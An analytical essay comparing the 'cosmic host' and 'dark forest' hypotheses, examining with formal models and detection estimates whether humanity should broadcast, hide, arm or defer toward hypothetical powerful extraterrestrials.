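# Do hiding from a hostile cosmic power and deferring to a benevolent one require opposite conduct?

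## The two hypotheses and the advice drawn from each

Astronomers have found no clear sign of intelligence beyond Earth, but people have still asked how humanity should behave if far more powerful beings exist. One answer is that such beings probably uphold norms of some kind, so a young civilization should try to learn them and fit in. The other is that such beings destroy whatever they notice, so a young civilization should keep quiet. Each answer is a posture, meaning a standing policy toward unknown powers that covers signals, growth, weapons and obedience. The two postures at first seem to be opposites.

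### The cosmic host

The first view takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), which uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or entities have preferences and agreements that "dominate at the largest scale". That scale includes everything that exists, even other universes. The host's members might be galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the operators of a simulation in which humans live.

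Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, mainly because there are several ways for one to exist. We may live in a computer simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator. Space may be infinite, as it would be if it is flat or open, homogeneous and simply connected, and an infinite space contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. A very large finite universe would support the argument nearly as well. String theory and some theories of cosmic inflation allow for a vast number of other universes. (The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics helps less clearly, since the branches that contain other civilizations may carry little weight.) Some religions posit beings who would fit the definition of a host. Finally, humans may one day build superintelligences that join the host or become it, though this route, unlike the others, depends on human choices. Bostrom also appeals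 to the self-indication assumption, a contested principle about reasoning from one's own existence. It favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply, and so favours big, crowded worlds.

These routes support the existence of very different hosts. An infinite universe guarantees powerful beings somewhere, but almost all of them are too far away ever to exchange a signal with Earth. Bostrom is much more guarded about the observable universe, which he says might contain other civilizations, though this is far from certain and arguably not even likely. So one can be confident that a host exists and still think it unlikely that one is near enough to hear a radio transmission or send a weapon.

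Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to defer to a host, in the sense of following its norms or wishes because it has authority, wisdom or power. The prudential reason is that humanity's fortunes may depend, directly or indirectly, on whether its conduct fits those norms. The moral reasons rest on three alternative grounds. Cosmic norms, or some idealized version of them, might be part of what morality consists in. Failing that, they might bind humans as house rules bind a guest, who has reason to respect even the ones that seem misguided. And if moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants or agrees to, beings who know far more than humans in almost every field are more likely to have found it. Bostrom recommends humble and cooperative conduct, and he extends this recommendation to any superintelligence that humans build.

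The definition requires only that the host be dominant, and Bostrom allows for hosts whose members work at cross-purposes or fight. Benevolence, meaning that the host wishes others well and upholds norms it would be good to follow, is therefore a further assumption. Without it, the case for deference is weaker. If the host is murderous, there is still a prudential reason to defer, perhaps a stronger one, but little obligation to do so.

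### The dark forest

The rival hypothesis, which assumes hostility, is called the dark forest hypothesis after *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It proposes that civilizations stay silent because they risk destruction if others detect them. This would explain the Fermi paradox, the contrast between the apparent likelihood of extraterrestrial life and the lack of evidence for it.

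Liu's characters derive the idea from two axioms: survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. They add a "chain of suspicion", in which neither of two civilizations can establish across interstellar distances that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful, and so on. They also add "technological explosion", the possibility that a civilization that is harmless today may overtake its observers in a short time by cosmic standards. They conclude that waiting to see how a neighbour turns out is dangerous, and that at least some civilizations will attack any that reveal themselves.

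The worry is much older than the novel. Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories of the 1960s featured self-reproducing machines that exterminate life, and in 1983 the astronomer David Brin pointed out that such machines would explain why we hear from no other civilizations, even if only one had ever released them. Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) compared humanity to an infant crying in a wood full of wolves. In the 1990s Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's *The Killing Star* argued that the safe course is to fire first, because light-speed delay makes diplomacy hopeless and a projectile moving at a good fraction of light speed is almost impossible to stop. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) lists the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle among the astronomers who opposed sending messages to the stars because somebody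 might attack.

Hiding and hunting are separate strategies, though the same fear can drive both. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses "dark forest" only for hiding from civilizations that may be hostile, and "berserker" for sending out probes to neutralize them in advance. Liu's version of the dark forest requires both strategies. The advice to hide makes sense only if hunters exist and choose their targets by what they can detect. If every civilization hid and none ever struck, broadcasting would be safe, and if probes visited every star regardless of signals, silence would protect nobody.

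### Fear and predation

A hostile host's reason for attacking matters more to the choice of posture than how hostile it is. A fearful host would destroy others because of what they may become, while a predatory one would attack for gain, whether or not it fears its victims. Liu's hunters are mostly fearful.

Baum and colleagues describe versions of both. Their selfish extraterrestrials might want food, slaves, converts, entertainment or raw materials. Several of these motives are weak. Following Carl Sagan, Baum and colleagues argue that a society that can cross interstellar space has presumably already solved its problems of food and labour. The chemistry of terrestrial life might also make it useless as food. Resources are a stronger motive. A civilization expanding as fast as it sustainably can would probably use up Earth's resources and destroy humanity if humanity got in its way.

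The other attackers in their analysis are universalists, who value the same things wherever they occur, without favouring themselves. A universalist that valued civilizations might watch humanity's rapid expansion on Earth, conclude that humanity would one day wipe out other civilizations, and strike first to protect them. It would prefer that humanity change its ways, but if it doubted that this would happen, it would have reason to act early, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Such a host is fearful, but for others rather than itself. It is also hard to classify as benevolent or hostile, because it could be a good neighbour to a restrained civilization and still destroy an expansive one.

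Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, draws a similar division in formal terms between a "survival-seeker", which wants to keep its ability to make decisions for as long as possible, and a "hostile", which values the removal of other agents' capacities. The match is imperfect, because a predator wants what its victim has, while Dam's hostile only wants the victim to have less. Dam also assumes that an agent's type is private, which seems right for the cosmic case because detecting a host would not reveal which sort it was.

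Proof of harmlessness gives a fearful host less reason to attack, but it does not deter a predatory host and may even reveal that its prey is defenceless. Weapons could have the opposite effect, alarming a fearful host and deterring a predatory one. The single hypothesis of "hostile aliens" therefore supports no definite advice except about being noticed.

### The claimed opposition

The two literatures conflict most directly over whether to be noticed. METI, or messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, is the deliberate sending of signals to possible civilizations. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of methods for finding alien technology, people have sent such signals since 1962, when the first went to Venus, and no policy guides or limits them.

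The hopeful case for METI rests largely on the zoo hypothesis, which holds that extraterrestrials know about humanity and could reach it but have decided to leave it alone. As *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) recounts, many writers since the 1970s have suggested that these watchers are waiting for humans to make the first move. Openness would bring a reward if those writers are right, but an attack if the watchers are hunters.

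Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, states the opposition outright, though for signals only. He writes the value of messaging as

U = pM − C

where p is the chance that someone detects the message, M is the expected value of their response to it, and C is the cost of sending. M can be negative, and nobody knows its sign. To take it as positive is what he calls "assumed benevolence", a policy that would make Earth more detectable than it is today. "Precautionary malevolence" takes M as negative and would make Earth less detectable. Between them lies "preliminary neutrality", which sets M to zero. On that policy Earth's detectability stays about where it is, and anyone willing to bear the cost may transmit until somebody actually finds an extraterrestrial civilization.

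Haqq-Misra also offers a proof that the sign of M is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can work it out. The proof fails. To show that a problem is undecidable, one has to show that solving it would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable, such as the halting problem (whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops). Haqq-Misra instead recasts the messaging question as a question about whether one particular program stops, and many questions of that form are easy. His simpler claim, which he credits to an earlier paper by Alan Penny, still stands. Without an actual detection, nobody has evidence that would settle the matter.

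Extended from signals to conduct in general, the opposition becomes the following argument.

1. A benevolent host rewards civilizations that are open and cooperative.
2. A hostile host punishes civilizations that are open and cooperative.
3. Nobody can tell which host exists, if either does.
4. So whatever improves humanity's prospects under one hypothesis worsens them under the other. Either the two cancel and humanity may ignore both, or it has to gamble on one.

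The cancelling option resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinitely generous God makes belief worthwhile. The reply is that many gods are possible, and they might reward different things. *Pascal's Alien Wager* (2014), an essay by the economist Robin Hanson in Cato Unbound, applies this reply to METI. Some aliens could help only those who speak first, but others could help only those who have sensibly stayed quiet for a long while, or could destroy newcomers who presume to speak.

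Hanson opposes broadcasting because he thinks the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. He guesses that extermination would be at least a thousand times as bad as helpful information would be good, and that a broadcast is less than a hundred times as likely to bring help as to bring destruction. Even at the limits of those guesses, the expected loss is ten times the expected gain. Someone with different guesses could reach the opposite verdict by the same method. But Hanson is right not to conclude that the possibilities cancel merely because we are ignorant about the host. They would cancel only if the odds and the stakes happened to balance.

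The bigger problem is that the first two premises equate openness with cooperation. Bostrom's paper recommends cooperation and respect for norms but gives no advice about broadcasting or hiding. The promised reward for openness comes from the zoo hypothesis, a separate conjecture. A civilization can be silent and peaceful, or loud and aggressive, and it is far from obvious that a benevolent host would prefer the second. Haqq-Misra's formula has the same gap because it assumes M is a fixed fact about the listeners. M may well depend on what they observe about the civilization, such as how fast it is growing or whether it is building weapons.

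The two hypotheses are compatible, since a broadcast could reach both a friendly civilization and a hostile one. Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether a civilization should strike a newly located neighbour. Ten of them assume that the civilization making the decision already knows of every other civilization, which none could know.

### Five choices and a test

Taking the posture apart gives five choices. The options below are coarse, but they are enough to show where the two hypotheses conflict.

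| Choice | Main options |
| --- | --- |
| Signals | Broadcast on purpose; leave ordinary leakage alone; reduce it |
| Growth | Expand as fast as possible; expand slowly; stay put |
| Weapons | Build weapons that could reach others; build only defences; build neither |
| Response to demands | Obey; bargain; refuse |
| Superintelligence | Build it soon; build it later, under tighter conditions; never build it |

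Two hypotheses oppose each other on a choice only if its options rank in reverse order under them. Suppose that under a benevolent host broadcasting is better than leakage and leakage better than silence, and that under a hostile host the order is the reverse. Then any change of option that helps under one hypothesis hurts under the other, and only a judgement like Hanson's about odds and stakes can settle the choice. But if all the options do equally well under one hypothesis, humanity can choose by the other alone. If the same option comes last under both, humanity can rule it out without knowing which host exists. Fearful and predatory hosts may produce different rankings, so each needs a separate comparison with the benevolent host.

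The rankings depend on a host's motive, as already explained, and on what it can detect and what it can reach.

A signal reveals Earth only to a host that would otherwise miss it. Radio and television have leaked into space for about a century, and city lights and the changing composition of the atmosphere are also visible in principle. A host that has already found Earth by these means learns from a broadcast only that humans chose to send one, though a zookeeper might be waiting for exactly that. A host beyond the signal's range learns nothing. The Cato Unbound essay points out that there may also be listeners the signal would reach who have so far been too distant, too inattentive or too unlucky to notice Earth. The argument over METI concerns them. Perfect concealment is impossible in any case. Dam reasons that whatever gives an agent its capacities must occupy space and cannot be absolutely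 cold, so it is always detectable, even if nobody has detected it.

The speed of light limits a distant host's reach. An exchange with a planet 50 light-years away takes a century, so a host there that heard a broadcast today would have to act on what it expected humanity to become in the meantime. Distance therefore gives a target time to develop, which gives a fearful host more to fear. A simulator has no such limit. It could presumably see and alter every part of the world it runs, so there would be nowhere to hide from a hostile one, although Bostrom notes that a simulator's purposes might require it to hold back. A third kind of host has no physical access to this region at all. Bostrom thinks even these hosts might have some influence here, by basing what they do in the places they control on their models of how distant civilizations behave. This would work only if those civilizations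 care about such places and take the dependence into account. Radio silence would make no difference to such a host, because it relies on a model and receives no signals.

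## When hiding from a hostile host works

Fearful and predatory hosts have different reasons to attack, but both must find a target first. Concealment means reducing the chance of being detected, so if it works at all, it works against both. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much quieter a civilization can become, what it must give up to do so, and how much danger detection would add.

### The choice to reveal or hide

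Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) turns these quantities into a formal model, starting from the two axioms of Liu's novel. Ou takes the survival axiom to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. The mathematics does not use the other axiom, about growth and finite matter. The axioms alone do not produce a dark forest, because they allow peace if civilizations can verify each other's intentions, if something enforces treaties, if defence is much easier than attack, or if neighbours interact often enough for cooperation to benefit them. Ou therefore adds five structural conditions. Two of them, the chain of suspicion and technological explosion, come from the novel. The other three are that no authority enforces agreements, that light-speed delay makes every exchange slow, and that striking first can improve the attacker's chance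 of survival.

In this setting, a civilization that has not yet been in contact with anyone can reveal itself or hide. Hiding is better exactly when

(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C

The symbols have these meanings (M and C stood for other things in Haqq-Misra's formula):

- λR is the chance that others detect the civilization if it reveals itself, and λH the chance that they detect it if it hides.
- ρD is its chance of extinction once others have detected it, and ρ0 its chance of extinction while they have not.
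- M is the loss from extinction.
- B is the benefit of contact.
- C is the cost of hiding.

The left side is the expected loss that hiding avoids. The right side is what hiding gives up plus what it costs.

If M is 1, gains and costs are measured as fractions of the loss from extinction. If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by 0.01 and detection raises the chance of extinction by 0.1, the left side is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. Hiding is then better unless the gains from contact plus the cost of hiding exceed 0.001. If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by only one in a million, the left side falls to one ten-millionth, and quite small gains or costs can make broadcasting the better choice.

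Zaitsev (2008), in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, compared deliberate messages with the roughly 1,400 sets of transmissions that astronomers had made to study planets and asteroids by radar. He concluded that extraterrestrials are a million times less likely to detect the messages. If so, a ban on messages that leaves radar running lowers the chance of detection by at most about one in a million. He compared total transmissions, though, and a message aimed at a particular nearby star is much more likely to reach a listener there than a stray radar beam is.

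Does such a small difference make broadcasting acceptable? It seems to in Ou's formula, but only because Ou counts B as a benefit that a civilization gets simply by revealing itself. In reality contact brings nothing until somebody notices. Let b be the benefit of contact once detection has happened. Hiding is then better when

(λR − λH)[(ρD − ρ0)M − b] > C

If hiding requires no sacrifice, as with not sending a message, the size of λR − λH doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011) makes the same point. Messages are wasted if nobody is there, so the relevant number is the probability that those who do receive them will do harm. With the figures above, contact would have to be worth more than a tenth of the loss from extinction to justify a broadcast. Hanson's guess about the stakes implies that it is worth a thousandth of that loss or less. A tiny difference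 in detection is therefore a reason not to sacrifice much for hiding, such as by shutting down a radar that tracks asteroids, but it is no reason to broadcast.

### Why silence is easier to defend than striking

Ou finds the case for silence much stronger than the case for attacking whatever one detects. The case for silence requires only that some hostile civilizations exist and that broadcasting makes detection more likely. For any fixed benefit of contact and cost of hiding, a large enough M then makes silence the better choice, regardless of whether attacks usually succeed or how far mutual suspicion spreads. Striking is harder to justify, because restraint can also be stable after two civilizations have found each other, and striking is safer only when strikes usually succeed. Additional civilizations also strengthen the case for silence, since each is another possible attacker.

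Two simulations favor hiding. In the first, a hundred civilizations, a tenth of them hostile, pass their habits on to successors, and attacks succeed 70% of the time. The share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in all twelve runs. When Ou removed the hostile civilizations and made contact rewarding enough, most kept broadcasting. In the second, civilizations apply Ou's formulas and learn from the attacks they witness. Newcomers start out believing that attacks are rare, so they broadcast, and in the median run only 13% of them survived 100 steps. Among the survivors, a median of 10% broadcast. Ou acknowledges that these results illustrate the model and are not evidence about the actual universe.

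### The premise that detection adds danger

All of this requires ρD to be greater than ρ0, which Ou considers a weak assumption. Hostile civilizations will attack even if all others hold back, so a detected civilization dies with probability at least πq, where π is the chance that the other side strikes no matter what and q is the chance that a strike succeeds. But this shows only that ρD is above zero, and ρ0 is above zero too, because an undetected civilization can still destroy itself or be destroyed by an asteroid. Ou's proof sketch then states without argument that πq is greater than ρ0. Ou checked the theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

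The obvious repair is to say that a detected civilization faces all its old dangers and the danger of attack as well. That gives

ρD = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0)πq

which is always greater than ρ0 if πq is above zero and extinction is not already certain. The repair works only if contact never reduces the old dangers. Suppose that ρ0 is 0.2 and πq is 0.05. Without help, detection raises the risk of extinction from 0.2 to 0.24. If friendly contact would remove half of the old danger, detection instead lowers the risk to 0.145, and being found is safer than staying hidden. The break-even point in this example comes when contact removes just over a fifth of the old danger.

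Past that point the advice reverses, and a larger M strengthens the case for broadcasting. Rescue can't be counted as part of B with ρD left unchanged, because Ou's model requires ordinary gains to be bounded and small compared with M, and the gain from being rescued from extinction is as large as the loss from extinction. The first simulation also leaves out rescue, since peaceful contact gives a civilization more successors but never keeps it alive.

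The premise is safe if the only powers in range are hostile, but open to doubt if friendly ones may be listening too. In Dam's model, an agent may value another's survival, and unobserved agents may help as well as attack. Still, there are reasons to doubt that help would outweigh attack. A helper 100 light-years away could do nothing for Earth until two centuries after the broadcast, so it could not reduce any danger that comes sooner. Kent also points out that whoever receives humanity's messages has apparently made no effort to advertise itself. A civilization eager to rescue strangers could broadcast its advice without waiting for a request, unless it was afraid to.

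Openness might also lower ρD by showing that humanity means no harm, but that would not deter a predator. Kent doubts that it would reassure a fearful host either, because a host that looked closely at Earth would find human intentions "at best, mixed and fickle".

### Selection for quiet civilizations

Kent's main argument also leads to silence, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh risks. Kent, a physicist, wrote the paper in 2005 and released it in 2011, after the journal *Science* had rejected it. He supposes that life has arisen often, that species from different planets have met fairly often, and that these meetings have frequently wiped out one side or left it much less noticeable. If so, the species that remain will mostly be inconspicuous. Some will have hidden on purpose. Others may lack the curiosity to explore or the wish to announce themselves, or may be so strange in form that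 nobody recognizes them as alive.

Many successful species on Earth live in full view of their competitors. Kent explains that planets might be different because they are separate and very far apart, so an inhabited one may be hard to find unless its inhabitants give it away. If an inhabited planet is valuable to others, the best way to avoid losing a contest for it may be to keep them from learning about it.

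Predators are conspicuous too. When a loud civilization suddenly goes quiet, distant observers can infer that something has taken it over and may come looking for the culprit. A predator that foresees this may leave loud civilizations alone, which would end the selection against loudness. Kent answers that this need not prevent every attack. Some species might attack anything they notice, others might watch for attackers, and others might sit still, with enough attacks overall to make conspicuous life rare. He also suggests that normally cautious species might destroy a loud neighbour because it could draw predators to the area.

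Kent admits that this may be wrong, and that even if such a competition occurred, quiet might not be the most likely result. The argument also works only if attacks keep pace with the arrival of new civilizations. In Ou's second simulation, loud newcomers keep appearing, so a sky with none visible suggests that they are rare, that they die quickly, or that human instruments would miss them. An empty galaxy would look equally silent. Kent's account of how hiding could benefit a civilization is coherent, but the silence of the sky is little evidence that this happens.

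### How much concealment Earth still has

Whether hiding would work for Earth depends on what others can already see. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away an observer with present-day human instruments could detect various signs of present or recent human technology.

| Sign of technology | Maximum range in light-years |
| --- | --- |
| Planetary radar, as formerly used at Arecibo | 12,000 |
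| NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser for communicating with spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution at its 1980 peak | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is a little over 4 light-years away, just too far for mobile networks to be detected from there. City lights would be visible only from the outskirts of the solar system. Humans have been sending the radar signals for only decades, so the signals have travelled far less than 12,000 light-years, but they will keep going whatever humans do now.

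The middle of the range is less certain. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, estimate that a typical transmission from the network is detectable to about 23 light-years, which includes 128 known systems of stars and brown dwarfs. They assume a less sensitive receiver and a wider signal band than Sheikh and colleagues do. But Sheikh and colleagues' figure of 65 light-years seems to assume too weak a beam. They give a 400-kilowatt transmitter an effective power of 965 megawatts, whereas the antenna gain that Fan and colleagues report implies about 420 gigawatts for an ordinary 20-kilowatt transmission. Combining that higher power with the wider band and the more sensitive receiver gives a range of roughly 100 light-years.

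Estimates for airport radar differ even more. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) describes preliminary simulations in which the world's airport radars together are detectable to 200 light-years. Sheikh and colleagues rank aircraft radar below the Deep Space Network. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, considers the combined radio emissions of a planet's transmitters, including radar. A worldwide telescope array could detect a civilization leaking a thousand times as much as Earth to about 330 light-years in about 1,000 hours of observation. Since signals weaken with the square of distance, the same search would detect Earth's emissions to only about 10 light-years. Searching for strong radar pulses is a different method, which may explain part of the gap.

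Some of Earth's radio leakage has faded. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) estimates that a receiver covering a square kilometre could detect television signals from about 50 light-years away. According to *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023), cable and the internet have since made powerful television transmitters a minor part of the total. Garrett assumes that leakage rises in proportion to energy use. If so, growth could reverse the decline, and an expanding civilization would leak more without meaning to communicate.

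A maximum detection range is also a poor guide to the chance that anyone is looking at the right time. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) objects that some long-range estimates assume an observer can collect Earth's leakage continuously for a long time, when the real sources are intermittent. Fan and colleagues' analysis of twenty years of Deep Space Network schedules supports this. They found that the network's beams had crossed only about 15% of the sky, and that an average point received 0.65 minutes of transmission a year. But the beams concentrate near the plane of the planets' orbits, and an observer who saw Earth and Mars line up would have had a 77% chance of catching one.

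These figures all assume receivers like ours, and a cosmic host would presumably have better ones. In Sheikh and colleagues' formula, range grows with the square root of the receiver's sensitivity, so an instrument 10,000 times as sensitive could detect mobile networks from 400 light-years away instead of 4. Earth is therefore fairly well hidden from distant civilizations at our level, but poorly hidden from those we have most reason to fear. Further silence would help mainly against listeners between these extremes, who have missed our other signals but would notice a strong or repeated one.

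### What masking would take

Besides staying silent, a civilization could hide its planet. Astronomers can detect a planet by the slight dimming of its star during a transit, when the planet passes in front of the star. Kipping and Teachey (2016), in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets*, propose hiding Earth's transit by aiming a laser at the observer's system and varying its power to replace the missing light.

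The power needed is modest. Hiding Earth from a survey like that of NASA's Kepler telescope, which measures total brightness over a broad band, would take a peak of about 30 megawatts for about ten hours a year. A cloak that worked at every wavelength would take about 250 megawatts. It would also need thousands of lasers to work against a good spectrograph, an instrument that splits light by wavelength. Leaving the transit visible and hiding only the oxygen and ozone in the atmosphere, which are possible signs of life, would take about 160 kilowatts.

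A civilization hiding from unknown observers would not know where to aim its lasers. Each beam covers one target system, and for nearby stars it is so narrow that its operators would need to know the orbit of the observer's planet. The cloak also doesn't block other ways of finding planets. An observer could measure the star's wobble as the planet pulls on it, and a wobble without the expected transit might reveal that somebody had tampered with the light. An advanced civilization caught hiding could look worse to a fearful host than one that had never tried. Direct images of the planet would also expose a false atmosphere. Kipping and Teachey conclude that the lasers might be better used for broadcasting.

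Radio transmissions could also reveal a cloaked Earth. The observers who can see Earth cross the Sun are in the plane of Earth's orbit, where Deep Space Network transmissions are about twenty times as frequent as the average over all latitudes. A cloak would therefore hide the planet from the observers most likely to hear it. Communicating with spacecraft by laser would help, because laser beams are much narrower than radio beams and spill less into space.

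### Hosts that cannot be hidden from

Hiding helps only if it changes the chance of detection. When λR and λH are equal, the left side of Ou's inequality is zero, and hiding has drawbacks but no benefit. For three sorts of host, either this is true or detection doesn't matter.

A simulator that can see everything might not bother to look, so a civilization could conceivably escape its notice by being uninteresting. But radio silence would be an odd way to do this, because the simulator does not need simulated radio waves to learn what happens on Earth. It could also observe the decision to hide and the reasons for it.

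An observer already in the solar system would not need extraordinary instruments either. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that the James Webb Space Telescope could distinguish the warmth of Hong Kong from its surroundings at about 30 times the Earth–Sun distance, as far away as Neptune. Humans are much worse at finding a silent object in space. The Arecibo radar could have detected a reflective balloon 41 metres across at only about 0.145 times the Earth–Sun distance, well short of Mars. Human searches are therefore far from ruling out a small probe.

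Silence may still be worthwhile after another species has found Earth. Kent's cautious species might tolerate a silent neighbour but destroy one whose broadcasts could attract predators. Silence would then lower ρD, the danger after detection, without affecting the chance of detection. Ou's formula leaves this out because it gives ρD the same value whether a civilization broadcasts or hides.

The remaining case is a host that predicts human conduct by modelling it. If its model is good, it will predict any policy of concealment, including a plan to stay quiet now and expand later. A host with no physical access to this region could not use its predictions to attack Earth, but a nearer one could use them to choose targets. It might see oxygen in a planet's air, expect technology to follow, and send a weapon before the first radio transmission. Earth's air has contained abundant oxygen for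 hundreds of millions of years, so hiding from such a host would have had to begin long before humans existed. Earth's survival is some evidence that no such host is nearby, but the evidence is weak because nobody would be left on an attacked planet to consider the question.

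## Arming against a hostile host and the security dilemma

A civilization that cannot count on staying hidden might arm itself instead. But weapons that deter a predatory host may alarm a fearful one. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make another less safe and invite a hostile reply. This can happen even when neither side wants anything the other has.

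### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Offence has the advantage if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, or if a state does better with its existing forces by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. Some weapons, such as fortresses, are recognisably defensive because they cannot be used to invade, but a tank is ambiguous because it can either defend a border or cross it.

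Together these variables produce four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Outsiders cannot tell the weapons apart** | The most dangerous world. A state that only wants safety has to arm as an aggressor would. | The dilemma remains but is milder, because states can protect themselves without threatening others as much. |
| **Outsiders can tell the weapons apart** | There is no security dilemma, though aggression may still pay. Peaceful states can show what they are by what they build, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | The safest world. States can defend themselves cheaply and without alarming anyone. |

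Nuclear weapons complicate the scheme because no defence can stop all of them. But attacking a state is pointless if it can still retaliate afterwards, so Jervis treats secure retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for defence.

### Spacecraft as weapons

Interstellar space looks like the most dangerous of the four worlds, because any fast spacecraft is also a weapon. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) calculates that a one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light has the energy of 107 million tonnes of TNT, about twice that of the largest nuclear explosion in history. At half the speed of light, the same object has about half the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. A probe like Daedalus, a British design from the 1970s, would carry more than twenty times the energy of that arsenal. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect such a probe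 only 12 to 24 hours before it hit Earth.

These figures are the same whatever the builders intend. A ship for explorers and a missile need the same engine, and a distant observer may see little else.

Asteroid deflection has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a device that can push an asteroid off a collision course could push another onto one. But an asteroid moving at 30 kilometres a second would take about 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. Deflection technology would therefore threaten a host's probes or settlements inside the solar system but hardly anyone outside it.

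Civilizations with very fast ships may also feel vulnerable. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* argues that ships travelling near the speed of light are easy to destroy. Time also passes slowly aboard them. If it slowed by a factor of 10,000, which the paper treats as achievable for a very powerful civilization, the travellers would age one year while potential enemies had 10,000 years to develop. Such a civilization would be dangerous to its neighbours and would have good reason to fear them.

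### When striking first is safer

How much fear would justify an attack? Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* answers this for two civilizations that have located each other. Each can strike or wait. A strike destroys its target with probability q, and if it fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Let r be the chance that the other side will strike, M the loss from extinction and K the cost of launching a strike. The expected loss from waiting is rqM. The expected loss from striking is (1 − q)qM + K, because the attacker is in danger only if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds. Striking is therefore better when

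r > r* = 1 − q + K/(qM)

Suppose that the loss from launching a strike is a thousandth of the loss from extinction, so K/M is 0.001. Then r* is 0.101 if strikes succeed 90% of the time and 0.703 if they succeed 30% of the time.

The value of r depends on what the other side is like. Suppose a share π = 0.05 of civilizations will strike no matter what, and the rest will strike only if they think it safer. The table gives a civilization's chance of extinction under each choice, ignoring the small downside of launching a strike.

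| The other side's conduct | Wait, q = 0.9 | Strike, q = 0.9 | Wait, q = 0.3 | Strike, q = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes only if hostile (r = 0.05) | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| If not hostile, strikes half the time (r = 0.525) | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Always strikes (r = 1) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

For both values of q, waiting is safer in the first row and striking is safer in the last. Mutual restraint and mutual striking are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. In general, restraint is an equilibrium when π is at most r*, and striking is one when r* is below 1. Both sides do better under mutual restraint, but each civilization has to choose without knowing which equilibrium the other expects.

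The middle row covers that uncertainty. An action is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to a side that, unless it is bound to strike, is equally likely to strike or wait. Striking is risk-dominant when q is 0.9, and waiting is risk-dominant when q is 0.3. For very large M, the threshold is q = (1 − π)/2, which is 0.475 here. Ou proves that if each side sees q with a small random error, both will choose the risk-dominant action, under fairly general assumptions about their prior beliefs.

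Raising the stakes has little effect on this result. A larger M shrinks the last term of r*, but the threshold never falls below 1 − q. A large enough loss could be sufficient reason to hide, but the risk of extinction counts both for and against a strike, because a failed strike can also bring extinction.

The payoffs also favor striking too much. When q is 0.9 and both sides strike, the table gives each only a 0.09 chance of extinction, although each is the target of a strike that succeeds nine times in ten. That figure would require each side to strike before the other, which is impossible. If chance decides which side strikes first, r* rises to 0.18 for q = 0.9 and to 0.83 for q = 0.3. With π at 0.05 and a very large M, striking is then risk-dominant only when q exceeds about 0.64. If the two strikes cross in space, as they easily could over many light-years, neither prevents the other,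 and waiting is always safer.

### Where the chain of suspicion stops

In Liu's chain of suspicion, each side also fears the other's fear. This seems to imply that even the smallest suspicion must grow until both sides are sure of an attack.

An earlier version of Ou's derivation reached that conclusion, and Ou corrected it in September 2026. It wrongly assumed that if civilizations see a 20% chance of attack, 20% of the peaceful ones will strike out of fear. Under that assumption, an initial threat of 0.05 grows to 0.43 after ten rounds of reasoning and to 0.93 after fifty. But each civilization strikes only if the chance of attack it sees reaches its own threshold. The assumption holds only if these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would require some peaceful civilizations to strike when they see almost no chance of attack.

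If peaceful civilizations are all alike, the chain at once either stops or makes a strike certain. When q is 0.9, the threshold is 0.101. An initial threat of 0.05 is below the threshold, so no peaceful civilization strikes, and knowing this gives nobody a further reason to strike. If the initial threat is 0.15, they all strike.

A nervous minority of peaceful civilizations can lead the rest to strike. Suppose that the initial threat is 0.05 and a tenth of peaceful civilizations would strike at that level of fear. The chance of an attack is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. That exceeds the others' threshold of 0.101, so they strike as well. If q is 0.3, their threshold is 0.703, so they don't strike and the chance of an attack stays at 0.145.

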